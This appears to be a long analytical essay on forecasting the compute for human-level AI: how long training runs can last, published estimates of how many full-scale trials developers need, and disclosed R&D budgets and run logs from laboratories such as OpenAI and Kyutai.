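Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month run on 2024 technology, chips would begin to lose much of their efficiency at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Specialised high-speed connections could raise this to about 10³⁰. A run of more than about 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible in three months, even at very low efficiency. Better connections might raise these limits by up to a hundredfold. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected actual runs to fall short of these theoretical estimates.

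The largest known training run, Grok 4, was about a twentieth of the size at which efficiency starts to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run will reach that size, 10²⁸ FLOP, in about 2027.

McCluskey's midpoint estimate for a trial and Cotra's lifetime anchor are both at most about 10²⁷ FLOP, well below these limits. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's higher brain estimates, a trial of 30 subjective years would take 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP and would need the specialised connections to run efficiently. The calculation Cotra gave more weight requires 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. A three-month run could not reach most of that range, even if a developer could pay for it.

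Byrnes also worried about communication because supercomputers in 2015 could not quite match AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's message traffic. If training had to move that many messages between chips, it might run no faster than real time and take decades.

He thought the comparison misleading, because most connections in a brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most messages would stay within one chip. He estimated that about a thousandth of the traffic would pass between chips, though a different way of counting nerve fibres gave him a fibre density about 17 times higher than the one he had used. He also argued that chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up its work, the simulation would run 100 times faster than real time. At that speed, 30 subjective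 years would take under four months.

### Whether copies can share experience

By Cotra's count, AlphaStar got about 10,000 lifetimes of experience in 14 days, which was possible only because it learned from many games at once. Byrnes assumed that a brain-like algorithm could not learn this way and would have to go through its 30 years in sequence. His 140 days would then depend on splitting one brain-sized model among the chips, which is harder than having many copies play separate games.

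A commenter on the article objected to this assumption, pointing out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a reasonable pace. Complex tasks also tend to allow large batches, so an AI that had to learn many of them could probably use as much parallel hardware as its developer could get.

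Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which ten identical copies of a model, each with the abilities of an eight-year-old, spend an hour on different activities. One reads about trucks, one watches a programme about baking and another builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether their developer could then combine what they had learned into one model, as good as if it had done all ten activities in turn. Byrnes thought machine-learning researchers would say yes, because they already do this, and biologists would say no, because brains did not evolve to do it.

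The commenter answered that animals cannot copy themselves, merge with their copies or store an experience for exact replay, so they could not learn in parallel even if their learning algorithm allowed it. The fact that they do not is therefore no evidence about the algorithm. Byrnes had used the biologists' position as a worst case and did not defend it. His own view was in between. He thought some things have to be learned in order, as a student learns multiplication before exponentiation, but he was "cautiously optimistic" that copies could learn about different subjects and merge often enough to save some time, though he did not know how much.

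The commenter is right that animals provide little evidence here, but this does not show that a brain-like algorithm would allow copies to merge what they learn. The evidence that it would comes from neural networks, which combine what they learn from many examples at every update. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned from tens of thousands of copies of the game running in parallel, as McCandlish and colleagues describe. For present methods, the critical batch size roughly measures how much experience copies can gather separately before they need to combine it. We can't measure it for a brain-like algorithm because no one has found one. Another commenter noted that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, which suggests that its method may differ from a neural network's in this respect.

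### Tasks with slow feedback

A faster computer does not help if the system has to wait for the outside world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that developers will find a way for AI systems to learn faster than people by 2043, assuming the developers have already found the other algorithms they need. People learn most kinds of difficult work over 20 to 30 years by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. An AI chef that improves its recipe after each soufflé cannot get through a hundred soufflés faster than a human chef. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if AI had to learn every profession this way, the algorithms and hardware might be ready by 2043 but AI chemists and lawyers would not arrive until 2073.

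They suggested three ways to avoid the delay, and thought that all three together would probably fall short:

- Developers could simulate the tasks, but there are many tasks and some are hard to simulate.
- They could collect huge records of people at work and train on those. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would be enough, because programs that learned games by playing had outdone programs that only studied records of games.
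- They could have many copies practise in the real world and update a shared model. The copies would waste some effort, since many of them would repeat the same mistake before the model changed.

Developers have since taken up the first two for work done on computers. A 2026 essay by the research organisation Forethought describes developers building practice environments from real software, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought also expects future AI systems to be able to practise new techniques across thousands of copies of themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to have been too pessimistic about tasks that a computer can simulate and score cheaply.

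Longer tasks support their view more. According to Forethought, a model now takes hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a reward, and what it learns still carries over to other tasks only to a limited extent. Developers may therefore need a separate environment for most kinds of work. Language models also train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

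The length of a task also limits the speed of training. If each attempt takes eight hours and the model needs 1,000 rounds of attempts and updates, training takes 333 days, however many copies work in each round. A simulation that runs ten times faster would cut this to about a month. Developers could also give feedback on intermediate steps, as Forethought suggests, so that the model can learn before it finishes the task. Neither method helps much when the result depends on a chemical reaction or on a manager's opinion of the work.

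For real-world jobs, Forethought suggests collecting experience from many people at once. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. This requires an algorithm that learns from recordings roughly as efficiently as a person learns. No such algorithm exists yet, but Forethought expects AI to discover one. Employers would also have to share the data, and for specialised roles an AI might still have to follow the one person who does the job.

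The 40% estimate applies to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost, but a trial needs only enough training for a developer to judge the system's generality. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also accept that once one system has a general education, its copies can specialise in different professions in parallel. The slow professional training they describe would therefore delay the use of a successful system more than it would delay the trials leading to it, unless general intelligence requires long practice in the physical world. Byrnes considered a case where a system has to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a robot, which would take years if copies could not share the work. He thought this very unlikely, because the system could learn mostly from videos, books and virtual reality and practise with a real robot only at the end.

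### How long training runs last

Developers seldom publish how long their training runs took. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post by a student who worked with Epoch AI in 2023, used only 95 of 746 recorded runs, mainly because the others lacked a duration. The longest lasted six months, in 2019. An Epoch employee later commented on the post that recent large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days.

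From data on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the length of training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected runs to reach nine months, about the longest it considers sensible, around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects slower growth, with runs reaching a full year in about 2029. Extrapolating back from these two dates gives roughly five to seven months for a leading run in late 2026, though individual runs may be much shorter.

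The idea of a longest sensible run comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a developer who wants to do as much training as possible by a fixed deadline. If the developer starts later, the same money buys better hardware, but there is less time to use it. If the computing power that the money buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. At that length, a short delay loses as much training from the lost time as it gains from better hardware. A longer run does less training by the deadline than a run of 1/g years that starts later.

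Better algorithms and larger budgets are further reasons to wait. The table gives the original results, a case added in May 2026, and Epoch AI's 2025 update.

| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
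| All three, with new chips added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, 2025 update | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The update assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that the longest sensible run lasts between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

The same reasoning applies to a trial that is too large for present machines. At Epoch's rates, a dollar buys about four times as much effective training as it did a year earlier. If a trial started today would take ten years, a developer with the same budget who waited 1.9 years could complete it in 8.6 months, about 2.6 years from now. An expensive trial would therefore delay the start of the search more than it would lengthen each attempt.

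The 2023 post found little sign that developers plan their runs this way. The average run used chips that were two and a half years old, and researchers who replied to questions said they could not predict hardware and software well enough to time a run around them. New chips arrive only every one or two years, so waiting a few months often doesn't get developers better hardware. Developers can also use their chips for other work after a run, which the model doesn't take into account. The post still found most of the calculated limits plausible, and suggested about six months as a rough limit for runs before 2030. In its reply, Epoch agreed that developers mainly weigh the gains from further training against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms improve at recent rates.

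Better technology is worth waiting for only if it makes the trial faster. Cheaper chips would not shorten a trial that had already reached the minimum number of updates, unless they also made each update faster. They would help even less if the system had to learn from real events in sequence, and a single trial could then still take years.

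## How many trials: three published estimates

Published guesses at the number of trials differ even more than estimates of what one trial costs. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, guessed a million in 2015. McCluskey guessed tens to thousands in 2017, and Byrnes guessed as few as one or two in 2021.

If every trial had the same chance p of producing a human-level system, developers would need 1/p trials on average. Cannell's guess therefore implies one success in a million trials, McCluskey's between one in ten and one in a few thousand, and Byrnes's at least one in two. Real developers learn from failures, so their chances should improve over time, but the rates still indicate how well they would have to understand a design before testing it at full scale.

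### Cannell's million lifetimes

Cannell made his estimate in an online discussion about how soon a large organisation could build human-level AI. Another participant pointed out that hardware equal to a single brain might take years to train one system, which is too slow for researchers who must try various designs. The participant asked how much extra computing this trial and error would need, and suggested ten or a hundred times as much.

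Cannell answered by counting designs in computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret images. Its most successful programs at the time were convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. He supposed that about 100 researchers had worked on them full time for 40 years, each testing 10 designs a year:

100 researchers × 40 years × 10 designs a year = 40,000 designs

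By this count, researchers tried 40,000 designs between the perceptron, a simple early neural network, and the convolutional networks of 2015. To extend the estimate from vision to general intelligence, Cannell multiplied by about 20, a factor he did not explain, and rounded the result up to a million.

He then calculated the cost, assuming that each design would need a "lifetime" of 10 years' experience and that running one AI in real time would occupy 10 GPUs, the chips that developers commonly use for neural networks. A lifetime would take 100 GPU-years, and a million lifetimes would take 100 million. At $1,000 per GPU-year, the search would cost about $100 billion.

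Ten GPUs per AI is a low estimate. Cannell credited a good GPU of 2015 with about 10¹² FLOP/s, so ten supply 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith later found plausible. Cannell had previously suggested 1,000 GPUs for one brain, and he expected ten to be enough only with very efficient future technology. With 1,000 GPUs per AI, his search would cost $10 trillion. In 2022 he estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ FLOP by age 30. A million trials of that size would take about 3,000 times as much computing as his original search.

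The cost estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that every design runs for a full lifetime. Cannell said that researchers had tested most early vision designs on small networks, and he expected them to do the same with general AI. If only 10,000 of the million designs ran for a full lifetime and each of the others used a thousandth as much computing, the search would take about 11,000 lifetimes' worth of computing and cost $1.1 billion.

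### Byrnes's one or two runs

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes was inclined to think developers would need "as few as 1 or 2" full-length training runs, plus many smaller studies. He gave GPT-3 as an example. He believed that OpenAI had chosen all the model's settings by extrapolating from smaller experiments, then trained it at full size only once, and that this run had worked well enough.

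Byrnes used this number to argue that training runs might delay transformative AI by less than five years. He called that plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25%, but not guaranteed. One or two trials is therefore a favourable case he took seriously, while McCluskey's tens to thousands was a guess at the number developers would need.

### The three estimates in FLOP

The three forecasters assumed trials of very different sizes, so the number of trials alone does not show how much computing each expected the search to take. Cannell's 100 million GPU-years, at 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, come to about 3×10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares this with the other two estimates, using McCluskey's midpoint of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain and reading his "thousands" as one thousand. The last column gives the cost at the price of Grok 4's training, about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

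| Estimate | One trial (FLOP) | Number of trials | Whole search (FLOP) | Cost at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 3×10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 3×10²⁷ | $3 billion |
| McCluskey, low end | 3×10²⁶ | 10 | 3×10²⁷ | $3 billion |
| McCluskey, high end | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 10³⁰ | $1 trillion |
| Byrnes | 10²⁴ | 1 to 2 | 10²⁴ to 2×10²⁴ | $1 million to $2 million |

Cannell's total equals the low end of McCluskey's, which is about six times the computing xAI used for Grok 4. About three weeks of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget would buy that much. Byrnes's total is at least 1,500 times smaller than Cannell's.

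The match between Cannell and McCluskey is a coincidence. Cannell expected 100,000 times as many trials as the low end of McCluskey's range, but each of his trials takes 1/100,000 as much computation. His estimate of the brain's computing power is a millionth of McCluskey's midpoint, and his trials last 10 years, ten times as long as McCluskey's shortest.

At Byrnes's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP per trial, Cannell's search would take 10³⁰ FLOP, McCluskey's 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and Byrnes's 10²⁴ to 2×10²⁴. Cannell's total would be a thousand times McCluskey's high end, while McCluskey's low end would be only five to ten times Byrnes's total. Much of the apparent gap between McCluskey and Byrnes therefore comes from their different estimates of the brain's computing power. At the lowest brain estimate McCluskey considered, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten trials of one year each would take 3×10²⁴ FLOP, close to Byrnes's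 total.

### Whether small experiments count as trials

Cannell counted every design a researcher tested, whatever its size. McCluskey and Byrnes counted only full-scale attempts, though they also expected a lot of experimentation on smaller systems. By their standard, hardly any of the 40,000 vision designs would count as a trial.

Including the smaller studies would raise Byrnes's estimate, but probably not enough to match the others. He did not say how many of these studies he expected. If developers ran 10,000, each a thousandth the size of a full run, they would use as much computing as ten more full runs. His total would rise to a little over 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cannell's would still be more than 250 times larger.

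Early development can take very few resources. A reader told Byrnes that a team of three had taken less than a year to turn a rough paper on a new learning algorithm into a working, scalable system, doing all the computing on an old laptop. They then used it to solve a practical problem that nobody had solved before. But the finished program was small enough to run on a wrist-worn device, so it could be tested completely on a laptop. Researchers could not do that with a system meant to have an adult's general intelligence.

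### Whether small experiments predict large results

A developer needs only one or two full-scale trials if smaller experiments settle nearly everything beforehand. For language models, researchers make such predictions with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), an attempt to work out whether future runs could match human abilities, uses a law that can be written as:

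L = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and N₀, D₀, a and b are constants that researchers measure by experiment. A developer can fit the constants on smaller models, then put in larger values of N and D to calculate the loss of a model that nobody has trained.

The computing needed for a run grows roughly with N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing can also use the formula to calculate which combination of size and data gives the lowest loss. For the 3.14×10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the formula gives an optimal size of 127 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The example shows how small experiments can replace a series of full-scale trials at different sizes, but it isn't an independent test of the formula, because OpenAI had used the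 same research to plan the model.

The small experiments had led OpenAI to a design that worked, but the recommended size was probably not the best use of its computing. A note added to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* in 2022 says that developers of later models such as Chinchilla seemed to get the best results by spending additional computing on more data instead of a larger model.

A scaling law also applies only to the kind of system researchers measured. McCluskey expected some features to need full-scale tests. If one of them makes no difference in a small system, a curve fitted to small systems can't show whether it works at full scale.

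Byrnes assumed that the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from current neural networks, so he saw no reason to expect the two to follow the same scaling laws. GPT-3 is therefore only limited evidence for his estimate of the number of runs. Developers could fit new scaling laws to the new algorithm, but they would first have to find out whether its small-scale results predict its large-scale ones, and that might take several full-scale trials.

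### Whether a flawed run can be repaired

Byrnes assumed that developers could often salvage a partly trained model instead of starting again. Suppose a fault appears when a run is 60% complete, and the developer has a copy of the model from the 50% point. Going back to that copy and finishing the run takes 1.1 times as much computing in total as a run with no faults, compared with 1.6 times for starting again.

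The count also depends on how repairs are treated. If a developer corrects a fault and continues training, that is still one trial, however many corrections it takes. Counting every restart as a new trial would give a higher number for the same work.

McCluskey was less hopeful than Byrnes about reusing trained parts, but both could be right if they had different faults in mind. A saved copy helps when the data was bad or a setting was wrong for part of the run, but much less when the design cannot learn something important, because the old parameters may be useless in a new design. Byrnes could expect few design faults because he assumed that researchers would already understand the algorithm.

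### Whether the learning algorithm is already known

Byrnes counted only the training runs needed after researchers had discovered the algorithm behind human intelligence and understood how it works, while Cannell and McCluskey included the search for a good design. Byrnes's estimate of one or two runs and McCluskey's of dozens or hundreds could therefore both be right, since Byrnes's runs could be the last ones in McCluskey's count.

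A reader asked Byrnes what would happen if the algorithm were too complicated for people to understand. He replied that developers could still reach human-level AI by having computers search a large space of possible algorithms, but that this would be a different scenario from his. It would also make the computing requirement more uncertain, because the search might find an algorithm very unlike the brain's. If the search had to train a million candidates at 10²⁴ FLOP each, it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, the high end of McCluskey's range.

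Another online commenter used the same hypothetical figure of a million full models. In that scenario, developers search for the right network components, how to connect them, and how to combine networks with other programs, learning something from each failed model about where to look next. The commenter did not claim that the search would be this hard, and thought it possible that any design with a few essential parts would succeed, given enough computing power.

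Byrnes argued against a search of this kind in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He wrote that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels images fits this description, because a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it has to capture countless details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, so a search cannot try it millions of times. People could also write one themselves, because it rests on a few general principles that they can think of, such as the idea that something seen once will probably appear again.

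He also appealed to the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aircraft over many generations and keep the ones that flew best. People likewise invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms. DeepMind's algorithm for AlphaStar had many components, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps the values of some settings. Byrnes did expect automated trial and error to help with such settings, like the number of layers in a network.

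When each full-scale trial is expensive, developers have an incentive to think and to run cheaper tests before they start one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will run a million full-scale trials, but it doesn't show that one or two would be enough. The ordinary engineering that Byrnes described includes trial and error and repeated testing, and inventors who understood the principles of flight still had to test their aircraft.

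Byrnes's 2025 forecast was at least as bold as his earlier one. He expected that once an AI of the new kind did anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further research to surpass people in nearly every field. He did not rule out that a single training run would be enough. This forecast also leaves out the work needed to make the new algorithm impressive.

### Vision research as a comparison

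Cannell's inputs were round numbers, and errors in them multiply. If the number of researchers, the number of designs each tested per year and the factor of 20 could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 27 million trials.

Cannell's count also partly reflects how long researchers waited for faster computers. He observed that the successful vision networks all descended from designs from the 1980s or earlier, so researchers had the basic idea long before they had computers fast enough to make it work well. They kept testing designs in the meantime, and every year of waiting added another thousand to his total. If fast computers had been available in the 1980s, researchers might have succeeded after far fewer designs, even though the problem would have been just as hard.

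Cannell gave a second argument for a shorter search. He said that whenever researchers became able to build networks of a certain size, they did not need many years to find out what those networks could do. He acknowledged that growing investment might explain much of this. His argument implies that the delay depends mainly on hardware, and that the number of designs tested in the past is weak evidence of how many more designs researchers will need to test.

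Vision is also easier to test than general intelligence. A researcher can show a program labelled pictures and count its mistakes. To test for an adult's general intelligence, a developer has to train the system for much longer and then examine it on many kinds of work. Each researcher would probably run far fewer than ten such tests a year. A million trials would therefore take longer, but that does not show that developers need more or fewer of them.

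Whether 20 is the right factor depends on how much vision has in common with the rest of intelligence. If planning, language and movement each require separate methods, researchers may have to repeat a search like the one for vision many times. Byrnes thought that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles vision and much else, runs one general learning algorithm. If he is right, vision researchers may already have done part of the work needed for the other abilities, and a factor of 20 could be far too high.

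### GPT-3 as a comparison

GPT-3 is more like a project that could produce human-level AI than vision research is, because a company trained one large system to do many things. Byrnes counted it as a success because it worked well as a language model, but by McCluskey's standard of adult-level intelligence it was a failed trial. GPT-3 therefore shows that a developer can reach a predicted level of performance in one run, but not that the first run planned this way will reach human level.

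Developers can track a model's loss throughout training, but they have no similar running measure of adult-level generality, and a low loss does not guarantee that a system is dependable. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers only need to make models larger. It concludes that even then, models reliable and general enough for actual use might be too expensive to train, and possibly to run.

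GPT-3 also differs from the system Byrnes expected. He thought a human-level AI would probably keep learning while it worked, as people do, and that what it learned in the first half of its work on a question could be essential to the second half. GPT-3's parameters stopped changing once training ended. A developer building the kind of system Byrnes expected would have to test how well it kept learning over long periods, and GPT-3's training is not evidence of how many attempts that would take.

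Byrnes took GPT-3 as evidence that a simple learning algorithm designed by people can acquire a common-sense model of the world, though he did not claim that GPT-3 was on the path to human-level AI. This evidence supports his view that developers will not need an automated search. It is weaker support for an estimate of one or two trials, because even a simple algorithm can take many attempts to find.

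### Estimates from budgets and past failures

Few other forecasters have estimated the number of full-scale trials. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* comes close, describing a hypothetical national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, spending $10 billion to $100 billion on each of "a few large training runs per year". Three runs a year for four years would total 12, near the bottom of McCluskey's range. But this is the number of runs a government might fund, and a project could spend its whole budget without succeeding.

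Forecasters can also reason from past failures. A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates the probability of human-level AI by a given year from the time spent on research so far, the number of researchers and the computing used. The estimate deliberately excludes judgments about how far the field has come or what steps remain.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success after a run of failures. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, all values of that chance are equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), and there is an even chance of at least one success within the next n + 1 attempts.

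The answer depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If researchers have tried 40,000 designs without reaching human-level AI, the rule gives an even chance of success within the next 40,001. If only ten of those designs were full-scale trials, and only those count, it gives an even chance within the next eleven such trials. A forecaster who uses the rule would therefore get a number thousands of times higher with Cannell's way of counting than with McCluskey's or Byrnes's, even if all three agreed on what researchers had done so far.

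## How many full-scale runs laboratories have needed

AI developers seldom publish how many full-scale runs they made before releasing a model. Several have disclosed how much they spend on computing, which puts an upper limit on the number of runs. A few have also published detailed accounts of their training runs, which come closer to giving the actual number.

### The share of spending that goes to final runs

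A final training run is the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development (R&D) computing spending that went to final runs. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, it was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai).

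MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Companies pay for much of a model's development some months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending over one year with the models it released over a year that began three months later. They estimated the cost of most final runs from the amount of computation:

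cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and, for most models, a top chip speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

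Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. The cost of a run varies almost fivefold between the cheapest and most expensive combinations of utilisation and price. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns.

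OpenAI's total is less certain than the Chinese companies' totals. Epoch AI calculated it from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7% of it. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

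In reports of laboratories' spending, "training" covers far more than final runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. If "training" meant only final runs, they would account for 75% of the combined spending. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two categories, so Epoch added them together.

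According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate training from research, so it also cannot show whether final runs still take about a tenth of a leading developer's R&D budget.

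### Final-run equivalents

If final runs take 9.6% of a budget, the whole budget would pay for them 10.4 times over. For projects that recorded how long their chips ran, the same calculation works without assumptions about prices.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the chip time that went into Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that the laboratory Kyutai built in nine months. It also quotes a figure for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, but that figure covers only the work on the cluster that did the final run.

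| Developer or project | What the share measures | Share of final runs | Whole effort, in final-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Spending | 22.6% | 4 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Spending | 12.3% | 8 |
| BLOOM | Computing on one cluster | 31% | 3 |
| Olmo 3 | Chip time | 17.8% | 6 |
| Moshi | Chip time | Under 4% | More than 25 |

These numbers are not counts of trials. Each company's final runs produced several models, and OpenAI's included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video model Sora Turbo. The rest of the money paid for experiments of many sizes, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), and models the companies never released. Because some of the money also paid for chips that sat idle between experiments or after a job failed, R&D usually gets fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run does.

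Budgets still limit how many full-scale runs a laboratory can do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, at about $2 per chip-hour, gives a cost of roughly $390 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 R&D budget on things other than final runs, which would have bought eleven or twelve more runs of that size if the company had done no other research. The same money would have bought nearly 12,000 experiments a thousandth as large.

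The upper limit on full-scale runs is lower for Olmo 3. Development used 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and the final runs used the other 31.5%. The computing used in development was therefore enough for about two more attempts at pretraining both models at full size. Some of it went to experiments to choose settings and compare mixtures of data, so the developers probably made fewer than two further attempts, and possibly none.

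### Moshi's 3,534 runs

Kyutai shared unusually complete logs of 3,534 training runs, covering every part of Moshi except its language model, Helium, for which it gave only totals. Of these runs, 1,472 failed because of bugs, badly chosen settings or designs that did not work. Nearly all the failures were small, and only four used more than one GPU-year (one chip running for a year). The whole project used 372 GPU-years.

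The logs also allow a rough count of full-size runs. Pretraining Moshi's main model took 35% of the project's computing, or about 130 GPU-years, and the final pretraining run took 3.9% of that, or about five GPU-years. Runs of more than five GPU-years accounted for 43% of this pretraining, or about 56 GPU-years in total, so Kyutai made at most eleven of them. It made 19 runs of more than three GPU-years each, including those above five.

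Only four failed runs exceeded one GPU-year, so most of these large runs must have produced usable models. Some may have been ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. Kyutai made 80 such runs, and thirteen of them used more than a GPU-year. A large run can therefore be a test of one design choice or a check for a scientific paper rather than a failed attempt.

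Not all of the main model's runs count as separate trials, either. Kyutai started the main model from Helium's parameters, so the model did not have to relearn language each time Kyutai tried a different way of handling speech. A strict count of trials would begin with Helium, whose development took about 6.5 times as much computing as its final run.

### Why new designs take more experiments

The same project shows how much the computing needed for development depends on novelty. Helium was a fairly standard language model. Moshi's main model handled speech in a new way, and its total computing was about 40 times that of its final training. Kyutai then built a speech generator as a variant of the main model, changing mainly the later stages of training. The final runs for those stages took 8% to 11% of the total computing used for them, compared with 1% to 2% for the same stages of the main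 model.

Denain and Wu looked for a similar difference between companies. A company behind the leaders can read about their methods, train on their models' output, or at least learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this account. It spent a higher share on final runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic says it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes from the two Chinese companies that ideas from competitors do not remove the need to spend heavily on experiments.

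The first developer to build a human-level system will have no finished example to copy. If that system needs a new design, Moshi's main model is a better guide than Helium or BLOOM to how much experimentation it will take. But Kyutai could test Moshi by talking to it, and it knew that language models of this size could hold a conversation in text. Developers of a human-level system would face a harder test and be less sure their design could pass it.

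### GPT-3 and OpenAI Five

OpenAI took opposite approaches to a large run in two older projects. It tested smaller models before training the largest GPT-3 model, whereas it kept altering OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, during training.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each trained on 300 billion tokens, so the computing each needed was roughly proportional to its size. The seven smaller models together needed about a seventh as much computing as the largest. Performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size.

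The GPT-3 paper presents one model with 175 billion parameters, which is consistent with Byrnes's belief that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once but doesn't prove it, since developers don't always report failed runs. Cost is another reason to think OpenAI did not repeat the run. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021), citing the GPT-3 paper, calls retraining the model "prohibitively expensive".

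OpenAI Five began training on 30 June 2018 and finished on 22 April 2019, nine days after it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) counts this as a single run of 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7×10²² FLOP. During those ten months, OpenAI changed the rewards, the game information the program received, and the network. The game's publisher also released new versions with different rules.

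After a change like this, OpenAI continued training from the old network, where developers would ordinarily train a new model from scratch. It used what it called surgery to convert the old network into one that fitted the new design and played equally well. If the program's inputs and possible actions stayed the same, the new network had to choose each action with exactly the same probability as the old one. When they changed, an exact match was sometimes impossible, and the engineers accepted an approximate one.

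OpenAI carried out more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. Eight days before the match against the champions, it used one to move the program to a new version of the game, which would have been impossible if it had needed to start training again. Because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, the program trained for only 180 of the 296 days between its start and finish.

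OpenAI Five counts as one trial because surgery let training continue after each change. If every change had required a fresh start, it would have counted as more than twenty. OpenAI later trained another agent from scratch, called Rerun, to check the method. Rerun used about as much hardware as OpenAI Five had at its smallest, or roughly a third of what OpenAI Five used at its largest. Including Rerun, OpenAI made two full attempts, although the first had already beaten the champions.

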